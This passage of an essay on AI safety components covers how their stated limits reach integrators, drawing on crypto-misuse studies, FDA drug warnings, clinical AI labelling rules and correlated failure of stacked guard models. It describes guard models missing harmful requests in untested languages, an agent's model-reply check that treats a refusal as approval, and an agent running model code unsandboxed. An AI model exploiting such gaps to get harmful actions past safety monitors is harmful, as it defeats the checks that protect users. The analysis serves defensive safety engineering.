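*Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 269 cryptographic flaws reported between January 2011 and May 2014. It found 17% in cryptographic libraries and 83% in applications. The paper describes that 83% as misuse of the libraries, but this overstates the misuse a little. In 79 of the 223 application flaws, the developer sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it, so there was no library to misuse. Without those cases, applications still account for 144 of 190 flaws, or about 76%. Inadequate certificate checks were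 the largest remaining group, with 42.

These are shares of reported flaws, so they don't show what proportion of applications have flaws. They also count a flaw in a library the same as a flaw in one small app. A bug in the GnuTLS library broke certificate checks for more than ten years and affected hundreds of software packages. If the same is true of AI safety components, most failures may come from how integrators set them up, while the supplier's rarer mistakes affect far more products.

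Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) analysed 936 open-source Java applications and found that 88.1% failed to use cryptographic interfaces securely. Earlier researchers had found a possibly dangerous misuse in 87% to 96% of the Android apps that used such interfaces. Not every misuse lets an attacker in, and Wickert and colleagues did their study partly because the earlier researchers hadn't checked how serious the misuses were. Even if only a tenth of these applications had a serious problem, that would be a lot, given that anyone can read the documentation.

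The pattern seems to have persisted. *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), by a Semgrep employee who reads security advisories for work, describes a series of cases in which the mathematics was sound but the code skipped a check. Semgrep sells tools for finding such mistakes, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Lazar and colleagues reached a similar one twelve years earlier.

### How long does a known flaw take to disappear?

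Security flaws have a notification system that stated limitations lack. A flaw gets an identifier, and a public advisory lists the affected versions and any version that fixes it. Scanners can then search products for the affected versions.

Even so, warnings often come late. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports covering 698 Python packages. The flaws often took more than three years to be discovered, and more than half had no fix when they became public. The paper also cites research showing that GitHub's review of advisories can delay the information further.

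These figures cover the time before a fix is available. Developers who depend on the package then have to install the fix, and Georgiev and colleagues found a case where this took years. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a widely used Java library, didn't check the name on a certificate. Version 4 did, but it was a major redesign, so upgrading took work. Several years after version 4 came out, Axis 2 and XFire, two popular packages that other developers built on, still included version 3. An app developer who used Axis 2 might never have heard of HttpClient or its flaw.

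Python's fix was slow to spread too. *CVE-2014-9365*, the public record of the missing check, links to a 2017 advisory from Red Hat, a Linux distributor, issued more than two years after Python 2.7.9 came out. The two cases don't establish a typical delay, but they show that a fix can be delayed at an intermediary even after the original maker has finished it.

A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product, is meant to help with the part of this problem that comes from not knowing what a product contains. One would have been useful to AECL, whose quality assurance manager told a customer that programmers had written the Therac-20 and Therac-25 software independently from a common base. He was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines, which AECL discovered only after the same bug turned up in both machines. But a list alone wouldn't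 have saved the patients, because nobody had yet traced the blown fuses to a software bug, so there was no known flaw to look up.

A list would also have only partly helped with HttpClient. An app developer could have learned from it that Axis 2 contained version 3, but would still have had to replace Axis 2 or wait for its makers to replace version 3.

Companies still know little about what is in their AI systems. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, an Oxford University cybersecurity centre, 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, so 78% is about 14 people, all interested enough in the subject to attend a workshop. It also doesn't separate companies that use bills of materials from those that don't. To show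 that these lists speed up repairs, researchers would have to compare how soon the two groups install the same fix.

### Software built around language models

Shifat and colleagues studied 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned components related to language models, and found no new kinds of coding weakness. The most common weakness, which lets an attacker run their own code, long predates language models. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when they collected the data.

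GitHub's advisories have no field to show whether a language model was involved, so the researchers had to read the documentation of 133 packages to find out. For example, a flaw in spacy-llm, a package for using language models to process text, let attackers run code through the templates that developers use to write prompts. The advisory's classification of the coding error is correct, but it doesn't show that the attack passes through a prompt.

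Shifat and colleagues also sorted 100 of the advisories by type of AI risk. Supply chain problems appeared in 44 and prompt injection in 18, while misinformation appeared in none. They suggest that these counts may reflect what people report rather than what goes wrong. That is probably true, because an advisory describes a defect in a package, and a model that gives wrong answers has no obvious line of code to correct. Advisories would omit a guard model that misses threats in Polish for the same reason.

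*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for missing checks in 496 places where 40 popular open-source AI agents call a language model and act on its reply. For each one, an AI agent that couldn't see the code worked out which conditions the call ought to meet. A second extracted the checks the code made, and a third compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the results.

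At 82% of the call sites, the program made some check both before and after the call. But 63% of the expected conditions were unmet, and only 5.3% of the call sites met all of them. Two-thirds of the constraints in the prompts were only requests to the model, with no code to enforce them.

STORM, a research tool, has a check of this kind, so someone could truthfully say that it screens its topics. A model has to judge whether the topic a user enters is suitable, replying "Yes." if it is and "No." with a reason if it isn't. When the model replies, the program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a reply that starts with a lower-case "no" counts as approval, as does a refusal to answer. The program also rejects the topic if the call to the model crashes, so STORM's developers evidently thought about failure but covered only one form of it.

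Documentation can also describe a protection that doesn't exist. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs Python code from a model's reply without asking for approval or isolating it from the rest of the computer. Its documentation describes the feature as "sandboxed", which means isolated, so reading it would mislead an integrator about the risk.

The 63% figure probably overstates how dangerous these programs are. Of roughly 1,700 gaps, Weng and colleagues found 114 on a path by which a bad reply could cause harm. They deliberately excluded gaps that arise before the model replies and those that only cause a crash or worse output. The 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of those faults in running software. A small change to the code stopped all 38, so the developers could have enforced the missing conditions with fairly little work.

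### How far the comparison carries

Security fixes spread slowly even with identifiers, advisories and scanners, so the stated limits of guard models, which lack these, may well spread even less effectively. But guard models have some advantages. A typical application depends on far more packages than anyone can follow, while the rail company's chatbot has one guard with one model card. And when a supplier runs the guard itself, as OpenAI does with its moderation service, it can improve the model for every customer at once without anyone installing anything, though customers then have to cope with a component that changes while they are using it.

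Certificate checks are also much easier to test than guards. A developer can present one bad certificate and see whether the program accepts it. Georgiev and colleagues thought proper testing during development would have caught most of the flaws they found. A guard that misses a fifth of harmful messages will still pass 80% of tests that use a single harmful message.

Whether a flaw counts as a limitation or a vulnerability is partly a matter of choice. Python's missing certificate check was a documented limitation in 2012. The old modules kept behaving the same way, but people stopped accepting it, and by the end of 2014 the missing check had a vulnerability identifier, a list of affected versions and a fix.

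Some of the limits in the Llama Guard supply chain could be handled like software vulnerabilities, because they belong to particular versions of particular software. For example, the any-guardrail library treats an empty output as safe, and on one of Cloudflare's interfaces, "block" only logs a harmful streamed reply. Someone could give each one an identifier, fix it and add it to a scanner.

Llama Guard 4's 57% miss rate outside English is harder to fit into that system. Meta could train a better model, but it would still miss some harmful content, and a bank and the maker of a children's game would disagree about how many misses count as a defect. A scanner could find Llama Guard 4 in the rail company's chatbot, but it could not detect which languages the passengers write in. The Ariane board's advice applies better here. It calls for stating the restriction explicitly and having someone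 compare it with the planned use before launch.

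## What does medical labelling show about whether written warnings work?

Medicine has long had the kind of declaration that the Ariane board wanted. In the United States, every prescription drug has a label listing which patients should avoid it and which other medicines interfere with it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the wording, so every doctor gets the same warning, and the date of each major change is public. Researchers can therefore use insurers' records to compare what doctors prescribed before and after a warning. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for a model card.

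Among medical labels, those for clinical AI are the most like a model card for a safety component. They describe software that makes predictions, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Like a safety component, a sepsis alert has a miss rate and a false alarm rate, may reach the hospital inside a larger records system, and may work worse on that hospital's patients than in the supplier's tests. Drug labels and device instructions are less similar, because a drug label helps a doctor choose a treatment for one patient and a device's instructions tell a nurse or technician how to use a finished machine. However, most of the good evidence about warnings comes from drugs.

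### Do doctors change what they prescribe?

Cisapride was a heartburn drug that could cause a dangerous heart rhythm in patients with certain conditions or on certain other medicines, including some common antibiotics. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the warning on its label, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about the change. Walter Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared cisapride use in the year before and the year after. At the three sites they studied, the share of users with a recorded reason not to take the drug fell from 26%, 30% and 60% to 24%, 28% and 58%. The number of users fell by about a tenth, so fewer people were at risk, but the stronger warning barely changed which patients got the drug.

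A similar warning worked much better. Clopidogrel prevents blood clots but can cause stomach bleeding, so doctors often prescribe it with a proton pump inhibitor (PPI), which reduces stomach acid. In November 2009 the FDA warned that one PPI, omeprazole, cut clopidogrel's effect by almost half. Guérin, Mody and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Practice Patterns of Clopidogrel in Combination with Proton Pump Inhibitors*, used insurance claims from 483,074 clopidogrel users between 2006 and 2012. The share who also took any PPI fell from 30.5% to 19.9%. Omeprazole use fell from 10.1% to 6.3%, and use of esomeprazole, a close chemical relative, fell from 12.9% to 5.3%.

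To follow either warning, a doctor had to check what else the patient was taking. A likely reason for the difference is that the clopidogrel warning was easy to follow, because a doctor could leave the patient on clopidogrel and switch the acid-reducing drug. The share of patients taking pantoprazole, a safer alternative, rose from 3.9% to 6.1%. The Python developers who ignored the pink warning box had no such easy alternative.

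The clopidogrel warning also reduced the use of drugs it didn't cover. By the paper's counts, the share taking lansoprazole, another acid drug, fell from about 3.6% to 2.0%. In October 2010 the FDA reminded doctors that the warning applied only to omeprazole. The effect may also have weakened slightly, since the odds of taking a combination were 7% higher in late 2012 than two years earlier. The true drop in omeprazole use may be smaller than it looks, because insurance claims don't include drugs bought without a prescription. Some of the researchers worked for Takeda, which sold competing acid drugs.

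The paper's abstract contains an error that would mislead anyone who reads only its conclusion. The conclusion puts the share of patients who still used a combination after the warning at about a third, but the correct figure, 19.9%, appears a few lines earlier. The third seems to be omeprazole's share among patients who were already taking some combination, which was 31.5%.

Montelukast, an asthma pill, shows how much a warning's effect depends on whether someone has already started using the product. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning, its most serious kind, about possible psychiatric effects, including suicidal thoughts. In *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026) studied commercially insured asthma patients from October 2017 to December 2022. They used an interrupted time series, fitting a trend to the months before the warning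 and then looking for a jump or change of slope afterwards.

Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who weren't taking montelukast started it each month. After the warning, that number dropped by 1.7, or nearly 30%, and stayed down. But the share of all patients taking the drug fell by only about 5%, from about 160 per 1,000 to 152. Most people who were already on montelukast evidently stayed on it. They or their doctors may not have heard about the warning, or they may have felt fine and seen no reason to stop.

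The warning came in the same month as the COVID-19 lockdowns, which could also have reduced new prescriptions. Shanmugam and colleagues checked this and found that the use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising. That makes the warning the more likely cause, though most of those drugs are used much less than montelukast.

If integrators behave like these patients and doctors, a newly published limit will mostly affect firms that are still choosing a guard model. The rail company's software firm has already built a guard model into its chatbot, so it would be much less likely to act on the new limit.

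Lower use also doesn't show that a warning did any good. Studies disagree on whether montelukast causes psychiatric problems, so some patients may have gone without a useful drug and avoided no harm. A developer who reads that a guard is weak in Polish could make the same mistake by removing it without a replacement.

### What happens across many warnings

Cisapride and montelukast could both be unusual cases. Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings on 16 drugs or drug classes. Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had a delayed effect or none. About a third of the studies were about antidepressants, so the review is better evidence about those than about drugs in general, and it is 14 years old.

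The more recent results that Shanmugam and colleagues cite are just as mixed. Prescriptions fell after boxed warnings on some antidepressants and on a drug for slow stomach emptying. They did not fall measurably after warnings on bupropion, another antidepressant, or on the painkiller tramadol used around surgery. Prescribing of fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics, fell after a warning about nerve damage but not after a later one about tears in the aorta.

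Dusetzina and colleagues also found that warnings are a poor way to get people to do something complicated. When the FDA advised closer monitoring of patients on a drug, doctors tended to prescribe the drug less, and monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced use in other groups too.

This suggests that conditions of use may often go unmet. Microsoft advises developers to add validation layers to Prompt Shields, which is extra work, as monitoring was for doctors. If developers react as doctors did, some will choose another product and few of the rest will add the layers.

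### When a warning can't fix the reading

Sometimes a reader believes a warning and still can't do much about it. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a fingertip, and dark skin can distort the result. Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which usually looks acceptable, the blood test found a dangerously low level (below 88%) in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

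In February 2021 the FDA warned that skin pigmentation can affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters. A nurse who has read the warning and sees a reading of 94% on a Black patient knows that the true oxygen level may be lower, but not by how much or whether this patient is affected. A blood test would show the true level, but nurses can't do one for every reading.

A label that gives only an oximeter's average accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The FDA's 2013 guidance allowed manufacturers to test an oximeter on as few as ten people, only two of whom needed to have dark skin. An average from that group can be correct even when the miss rate is three times as high for some patients. OpenAI avoided this problem by reporting its abuse-image classifier's results separately by race.

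In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would raise the number of people in an oximeter test to at least 150 and include a wider range of skin tones. The draft also covers labelling, but the larger test seems more valuable, because a manufacturer that has to measure the gap in accuracy between skin tones has more reason to eliminate it.

### What the public can learn about medical AI

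The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. Most reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence. Most of these summaries lack details on study design, sample size and patient demographics, according to a 2025 analysis that The Regulatory Review cites.

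John Lin and colleagues (2025) counted what was missing from the summaries for 691 AI devices. Of these summaries, 95.5% gave no demographic information. Only 24% gave the device's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, so a hospital relying on them couldn't work out a miss rate for about three-quarters of the devices. Only 6.1% described risks to health.

A hospital that buys a device gets a label with fuller instructions than the summary, so these figures don't show that buyers lacked the information. But they do show that even when a regulator can keep a product off the market, the public documents can be much like the model cards on Hugging Face, which contain plenty about what the product is and little about when it fails.

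In January 2025 the FDA published a second draft, on AI-enabled devices, with recommendations for labelling and an example model card. FDA guidance is advice, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The agency has also asked for public comments on how to measure a device's performance after it goes on sale. In August 2026 The Regulatory Review described that work as still preliminary.

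### Why warnings come last in device safety

Device manufacturers manage risk under an international standard, ISO 14971, which lists the ways to control a risk in order of priority:

1. Make the design itself safe.
2. Add protective measures to the device or to the way the company manufactures it.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

A warning works only if somebody reads it, remembers it at the right moment and has a good alternative, whereas a safer design works for everyone, including people who never open the manual. The Therac-25's manufacturer first provided safety information in its letter about taping over a key, and only later announced a protective measure, the circuit that cut off the beam.

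A 2012 European edition of the standard was even stricter, and told manufacturers not to count information for users as reducing risk at all. That seems too strict, given that omeprazole use among clopidogrel patients fell by more than a third after a warning. But it is hard to predict how much a warning will reduce risk, and a manufacturer that counts on a large reduction may get little, as happened with cisapride.

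For the rail company's guard model, the safest option would be for the lab to train it on Polish and test the result. The next safest would be for the gateway to detect languages the guard doesn't support and send those messages to a person. Writing "English only" on the model's card is the least safe of the three, but at present it is often the only one anybody has done.

### The model card that became law

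Hospitals had good reasons to want labels for AI. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis alert made by Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, on 38,455 hospital stays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alert scored 0.63, though Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only about one alarm in eight was correct. Epic overhauled the tool in 2022, before any labelling rule existed, possibly because of this outside test and the criticism that followed.

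In March 2020, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation published what it calls the first AI product label in healthcare, for its own sepsis tool. Its *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* notes that the US government cited this label several times in HTI-1, a rule that made such labels compulsory for some software.

The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies medical records software. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products. An ONC timeline (2023) set the start date at 1 January 2025. From then on, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, which the rule calls source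 attributes.

Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* explains that ONC originally proposed 14 attributes. It ended up with 31 in nine categories, including who paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, uses to avoid, how it performed on outside data and when the developer would next update and test it. Selected hospital staff also had to be able to edit the entries, so a hospital could add what it had learned from its own patients. Few model cards allow this. Separately, developers had to assess and reduce the risks of their tools.

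Some of these facts would help only a reader who understood what they implied. In a letter to the government, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the country used to pick patients for extra care. It treated past spending as a sign of medical need. Black patients often have less access to care, so less is spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A card could have accurately stated that the algorithm used spending to predict need, but a hospital would still have had to notice why that was a problem.

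The rule also had gaps that resemble those in the Llama Guard supply chain. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, ONC first proposed to cover any predictive tool that certified software connects to, but after complaints it limited the duty to tools the software company itself supplies. A hospital that built its own sepsis alert or bought one elsewhere might get no card. Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule* reports that ONC also dropped a plan to make software show clearly when another company's attributes were unavailable. A doctor who saw nothing about a tool's limits couldn't tell whether anyone had looked for them.

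### The proposal to remove it

In December 2025, less than a year after the cards became compulsory, ONC proposed to abolish them in a new rule, HTI-5. Its main reason was that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the cards had improved patient care, for instance by getting a bad algorithm removed or prompting a hospital to test one on local data (Healthcare Dive, 2025).

The California Department of Justice counts four arguments in the proposal to remove the card requirement. The first is that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and that ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited even one attribute. The second is that the expected savings had not appeared. The third is that other technology companies that sell medical AI didn't face the same requirement, and the fourth is that removing it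 would encourage innovation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered with evidence from his office's inquiry into hospital algorithms, which began in 2022. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on the vendor's own assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they couldn't see how the vendor had built it. Half of the AI developers Gao and colleagues interviewed had described relying on suppliers in a similar way. The inquiry shows that hospitals lacked information, but not that they used the cards once they had them.

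Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) cited another in which 72% of doctors said they would find performance data useful. These surveys are weak evidence, because nearly everyone will agree that more information would be useful when they don't have to spend time reading it.

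AMIA's better argument is that ONC was looking at the wrong readers. The cards are mainly for the committees that choose a hospital's AI tools, which can then give doctors simpler instructions. AMIA wouldn't expect a doctor to open a card during an appointment. The Regulatory Review argued similarly that purchasing and quality staff needed a standard set of facts to compare vendors. If that is right, the number of clinicians who clicked on a card would be a poor measure of its value.

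Some of AMIA's doctors said they wouldn't trust an AI tool unless they could see how its developer had trained it, even if they didn't always look. AMIA counts this in favour of the cards, but if a card that nobody reads makes doctors trust a tool more, a bad tool with a card could do more harm than a bad tool without one.

### What the final rule did

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives its main effective date as 28 December. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the agency retreated on much of its proposal. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. According to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, the final rule removes 14 and revises seven more.

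The final rule did not keep the cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to show the source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep both up to date. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of records software, welcomed several of the rule's changes but did not mention the cards.

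Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and that some made AMIA's point about who reads them. ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

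That last reason leaves a gap, since the FDA doesn't review many of these tools as devices. AMIA had pointed out in February that new FDA guidance further narrowed the agency's oversight of such software. This looks a lot like what Widder and Nafus found in their interviews, where the engineers each thought the ethical questions belonged to somebody else in the chain.

The discrimination rule applies to hospitals, which must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use factors such as race, sex or age. The California Department of Justice argued that this would be much harder without the cards. Removing the supplier's duty while keeping the hospital's puts the burden on the last organisation in the chain. In the game that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied, doing that can make a product less safe than having no rule at all. The comparison is loose, but a hospital is in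 a worse position than the specialist firm in that game, because it usually can't repair the supplier's model.

### Is a year without evidence a reason to repeal?

The drug studies suggest that such evidence takes years to appear. Smalley and colleagues published about two and a half years after the cisapride warning, and the clopidogrel and montelukast studies each appeared about six years after the warning it examined. A regulator that looked for published evidence one year after each warning would have missed these studies of both the failure and the successes.

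Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the cards work, and that if they do, there is a 5% chance of public evidence within a year. Finding no evidence should then lower the 50% only to about 49%. If researchers had had five years to do a study, and that chance were 70% instead of 5%, finding no evidence should lower the 50% to about 23%. These percentages are guesses, but with any plausible ones, finding no evidence in the first year would tell us almost nothing about whether the cards work.

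ONC also doesn't seem to have looked for evidence. AMIA asked what literature review or monitoring had led to its conclusion. Software companies and hospitals would hold the records of who opened a card, and neither had any reason to publish them. But ONC already had a separate scheme for developers to report how people use certified software, and it could have used that to ask for a count of opened cards.

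When an agency does check, it can learn a lot in a few months. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, is running a pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports, from records a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit, that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. A model card would not have included that figure, because it comes from monitoring the tool in use.

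There is still a reasonable case for repeal. AMIA itself says the evidence is too thin to judge how well the cards work, and a government shouldn't keep every costly rule until somebody proves it useless. ONC had no good evidence of benefit when it introduced the cards either. It expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or $108 million a year, but that total covers the whole rule, including 13 or more unrelated criteria, so it is hard to weigh against the cards alone. AMIA adds that developers had already paid to build the card displays, so keeping them would have cost mainly maintenance.

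On balance, the silence supports neither side, and ONC gave it too much weight. It would have been safer to keep the cards for three more years, require developers to report how often hospital staff opened or edited them, and ask hospitals whether a card had ever changed what they bought. If almost nobody had used the cards by then, the case for repeal would have been strong.

### How far this carries over to AI builders

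A drug label describes exactly what the patient will swallow, because the doctor can't alter the pill and only has to decide whether this patient should have it. An integrator, however, changes the product. The rail company's software firm picks the guard's threshold, writes the code around it and decides what happens when the guard returns nothing. Even if the firm read the supplier's label carefully, the label would no longer fully describe the resulting component.

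Doctors also had to remember the cisapride warning every time they prescribed the drug, in the middle of a busy clinic. An integrator can read "English only" once, without that time pressure, and write a rule that sends every Polish message to a person. That rule is a protective measure, the second of the options in ISO 14971, and nobody has to remember the warning again. But if the integrator misses the warning, every passenger is affected, whereas a doctor who forgets it endangers only their own patients.

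Doctors also face more pressure to heed warnings than developers do, and they get more help. They can lose their licence or be sued by patients, and a pharmacist often checks for dangerous combinations. FDA warnings reach them through letters and the news, while a developer choosing a guard model typically has only the card. Many drug warnings had little effect even with all this support, so it would be optimistic to expect a card alone to do better with the same kind of reader.

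The hospital committees that AMIA described are a closer match for integrators. They choose software for a whole organisation, can have it tested locally and may set its alarm thresholds. By the time the duty ends in late December 2026, many of them will have had a legal right to a standard card for almost two years. A study of what they did with it would probably have told AI suppliers more than another study of prescriptions. Such a study is still possible. Hospitals can write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and researchers could compare the tools they buy and the faults they catch with those of hospitals that don't ask for the attributes.

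## Do stacked safeguards fail together?

An integrator who doubts that anyone will read a component's warnings can add a second component, as Microsoft advises for Prompt Shields, and hope that it catches what the first one misses. The second layer helps less if it misses the same cases as the first, which engineers call correlated failure. When failures are highly correlated, two layers can cost twice as much as one and protect people only slightly better.

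### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose the rail company's software firm screens every message with two guard models and blocks the message if either guard flags it. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful messages that both guards miss. It equals the first guard's miss rate, *p*₁, multiplied by the second guard's miss rate on the messages the first missed. If the two guards' errors are independent, the second guard's miss rate on those messages is the same as its miss rate on all harmful messages, *p*₂, so the joint miss rate is *p*₁ × *p*₂. Two independent guards that each miss 10% of harmful messages would together miss 1%.

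The second safeguard can do much worse than its published rate on messages that get past the first, as Llama Guard 3 did on requests that a model had already failed to refuse.

Statisticians measure this dependence with φ (phi), the correlation between two yes/no outcomes. Give each guard a score of 1 when it misses a harmful message and 0 when it catches one. The average of the two scores multiplied together is the joint miss rate, *P*, so the covariance of the scores is *P* − *p*₁*p*₂. A score that equals 1 with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

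φ = (*P* − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

and rearranging this gives the joint miss rate:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When φ is 0, the guards miss independently. When two guards are identical, φ is 1 and the second adds nothing, as with Ariane 5's backup unit, which ran the same software as the main one. If both guards miss 10% and φ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%. The second guard still cuts misses by more than half, but the firm expected it to cut them by nine-tenths.

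φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, because two guards can't both miss more cases than the better one misses alone. If one guard misses 10% and the other 50%, φ is at most 0.33, even if the worse guard misses everything that the better one does. A modest φ can therefore hide a complete overlap.

False alarms combine differently, because either guard can block a harmless message. If the false alarms are independent, with rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the stack wrongly blocks a share of 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) of harmless messages. Two guards with false alarm rates of 1% each would wrongly block about 19,880 of the rail chatbot's 999,000 harmless requests, up from 9,990 with one guard. The total would be lower if the guards tended to flag the same harmless requests.

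### Some cases are hard for everyone

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, so that if one version failed, another could still work. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that keeping the teams apart isn't enough to make their programs fail independently.

Their argument needs only one new quantity. Imagine all the programs that teams might write to a given specification, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. This is the difficulty of *x*. Now pick two of the programs at random. Both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², because nothing links the two choices. Averaging over all the inputs the programs will receive gives

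*P* = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. In any realistic task, two programs will therefore fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, even if they were written independently, because an input on which one has failed is probably hard for the other too.

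The same thing happens with guard models and languages. In the rail chatbot example, the guard misses 10% of the 700 harmful requests in tested languages and 50% of the 300 in untested ones, or 22% of all 1,000. The firm adds another company's guard, which has the same weakness. The two guards' errors are independent within each group of languages.

Multiplying 22% by 22% gives 4.8%, so the firm would expect 48 requests to get past both guards. The real number is 82 (700 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.5 × 0.5). φ is about 0.2, although neither guard influences the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example from India, in which neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can read Telugu written in another script. Multiplying their miss rates for English would not show how many of those requests get past both.

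The gap can be far larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on about 0.0034% of inputs. But the failures cluster on a few difficult inputs, so both programs fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

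### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program separately that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases.

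Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on fewer than 130 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear, and the students hadn't copied from each other, since the common faults the researchers had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common ones.

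Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short. They did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when three of the programs voted, the trio was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Some trios were still considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular trio will be reliable.

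### When deliberate differences help

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if one team has to use method A and another has to use method B, so that different inputs are hard for each. The joint failure rate becomes

*P* = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

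Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The rail company's firm could get this result by choosing a different second guard. Suppose the new guard's maker trained it mainly on the languages of the 300 requests, so that it misses 10% of those requests and 27% of the requests in other languages. Its overall miss rate is still 22%. Together with the original guard, it lets through about 34 requests, compared with 82 for the pair that shared a weakness and 48 for an independent pair.

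Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, although they thought using two different methods would usually beat using one method twice if the methods were equally good. If method B is much worse than method A, a pair built with one of each can fail more often than two programs built with A. Diversity can also increase failures when a majority has to agree. For example, if a firm tries to reduce false alarms by blocking a message only when two of three guards object, making the guards more different could lead to more misses. The practical advice from this work is therefore to measure how often the particular versions fail together.

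### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) did this for components that decide whether to allow an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database or sending a password somewhere. Yang collected 1,119 labeled actions from three sets of examples: 560 that a safeguard should block, 180 that deserved a warning, and 379 that were harmless.

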